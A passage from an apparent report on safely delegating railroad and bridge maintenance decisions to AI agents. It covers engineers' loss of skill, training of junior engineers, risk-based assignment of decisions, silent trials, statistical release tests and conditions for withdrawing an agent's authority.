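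No published study seems to measure loss of skill among infrastructure engineers. If their ability to correct an agent fell by the same proportion as detection in the Polish study, c would drop from 40% to about 32%. With w still at 3%, the break-even accuracy would fall from 93% to about 91%. An operator whose own use of the agent had caused this decline could then conclude that its engineers no longer add anything.

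### How would new engineers learn?

Junior engineers learn partly by collecting records and noticing conflicts between them. If an agent does that work, these engineers may have to judge cases without ever having assembled one.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm's choice of how much work to give people when an AI does it better. Involving less skilled workers lowers output today but builds skills the firm may need when the AI fails. Trained workers can leave, so an operator may be tempted to let other firms pay for training. Price (2026) warns in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that training and career pipelines could collapse if employers assume permanent automation is close.

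An operator could have each junior engineer build two cases a week by hand before seeing the agent's versions, then discuss the differences with a senior engineer. If collecting the evidence takes 25 minutes and the discussion takes 20, 100 cases a year would take about 75 hours of the junior's time and 33 hours of the senior's. Comparing the versions would also show which records the agent had missed, so the training would provide some of the operator's testing of the agent. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement with engineers.

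### Sorting decisions by risk

An operator can delegate some decisions to AI and keep others. In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) use a task's risk and complexity to decide whether an AI should work alone, assist a person or challenge the person's view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly reserves human approval of individual decisions for those with the highest stakes, because people who must approve every decision end up rubber-stamping them when volumes are high.

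The table applies this approach to assets. Its assignments are suggestions, and the law may require an engineer in more of the rows.

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Can someone reverse it in time? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule routine greasing | A late or wasted job | Yes | The agent, with random checks |
| Send an inspector to measure a girder again | A wasted visit | Yes | The agent, within a budget |
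| Postpone a pump repair | Damage that builds up | Usually, if sensors work | An engineer, until a trial supports delegation |
| Lift a bridge's weight limit | A possible collapse | Perhaps not | An engineer, with a second opinion |
| Keep a bridge with a cracked main beam open | Many deaths | Perhaps not | Two engineers who judge separately |

Reliability has to be measured separately for each kind of decision. Adelard warns that an agent's confidence values are not probabilities, so they are a poor substitute for this measurement.

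*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a way to test which AI answers can be released without expert review. One AI answers a question and another scores the answer. Experts judge a sample, and a statistical test finds score cut-offs at which the error rate among released answers is very likely to be below a chosen limit. On questions about financial reports, the share of answers released rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts judged more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, against a limit of 5%. Simpler rules that trusted consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

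About three-quarters of the questions still went to people. The method also controls only the average error rate, and thousands of correct greasing schedules could keep that average low despite a few wrong decisions about cracks. An operator would therefore have to test dangerous decisions separately.

### Running the agent silently first

Before delegating anything, an operator can run a silent trial. The agent writes a case for each real decision, but engineers decide without seeing it, so a bad proposal cannot affect the asset.

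The operator should not simply count how often the agent agrees with the engineers. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the engineers are right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on a yes-or-no decision in:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of cases

An agent that is better than the engineers would therefore appear to be right only 86% of the time. Scoring the agent fairly requires physical evidence, such as what crews find when they open a pump.

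A silent trial also cannot show how engineers will respond to the agent's cases, or what happens when people do fewer inspections. Several railroads in earlier test programmes never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum. In its 2025 decision, the Federal Railroad Administration states that data from a railroad that keeps all its inspections cannot show that reducing them is safe. Norfolk Southern obtained the waiver in August 2026 but has kept its usual inspections around Altoona, Pennsylvania, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). So two derailments near the town since then are not evidence that fewer inspections caused harm.

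After a silent trial, the operator could show engineers the agent's cases and later delegate one low-risk type of decision to the agent. Adelard suggests a similar progression for nuclear sites, where a new system might act only on request before it gets more autonomy.

### Deciding in advance when to withdraw authority

An operator should set the conditions for widening or withdrawing an agent's authority before the trial, when no savings depend on the decision. Suppose the operator accepts a 2% error rate on greasing schedules, checks 60 randomly chosen schedules each quarter, and withdraws the agent's authority if it finds four or more errors. An agent with a 2% error rate would lose its authority by chance in about 3% of quarters. If the error rate rose to 8%, the check would detect the increase in about 72% of quarters.

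A 28% chance of missing the change for three months may be tolerable for greasing. For a decision that could hide a dangerous crack, a single serious miss should suspend the agent's authority until engineers know the cause. The agent should also return to a silent trial when it gets a new model version or an unfamiliar type of asset.

Withdrawal also requires people who can take over. A railroad that exceeds the federal defect limits has to restore its second weekly inspection the following week, so it must keep enough trained inspectors to do the work.
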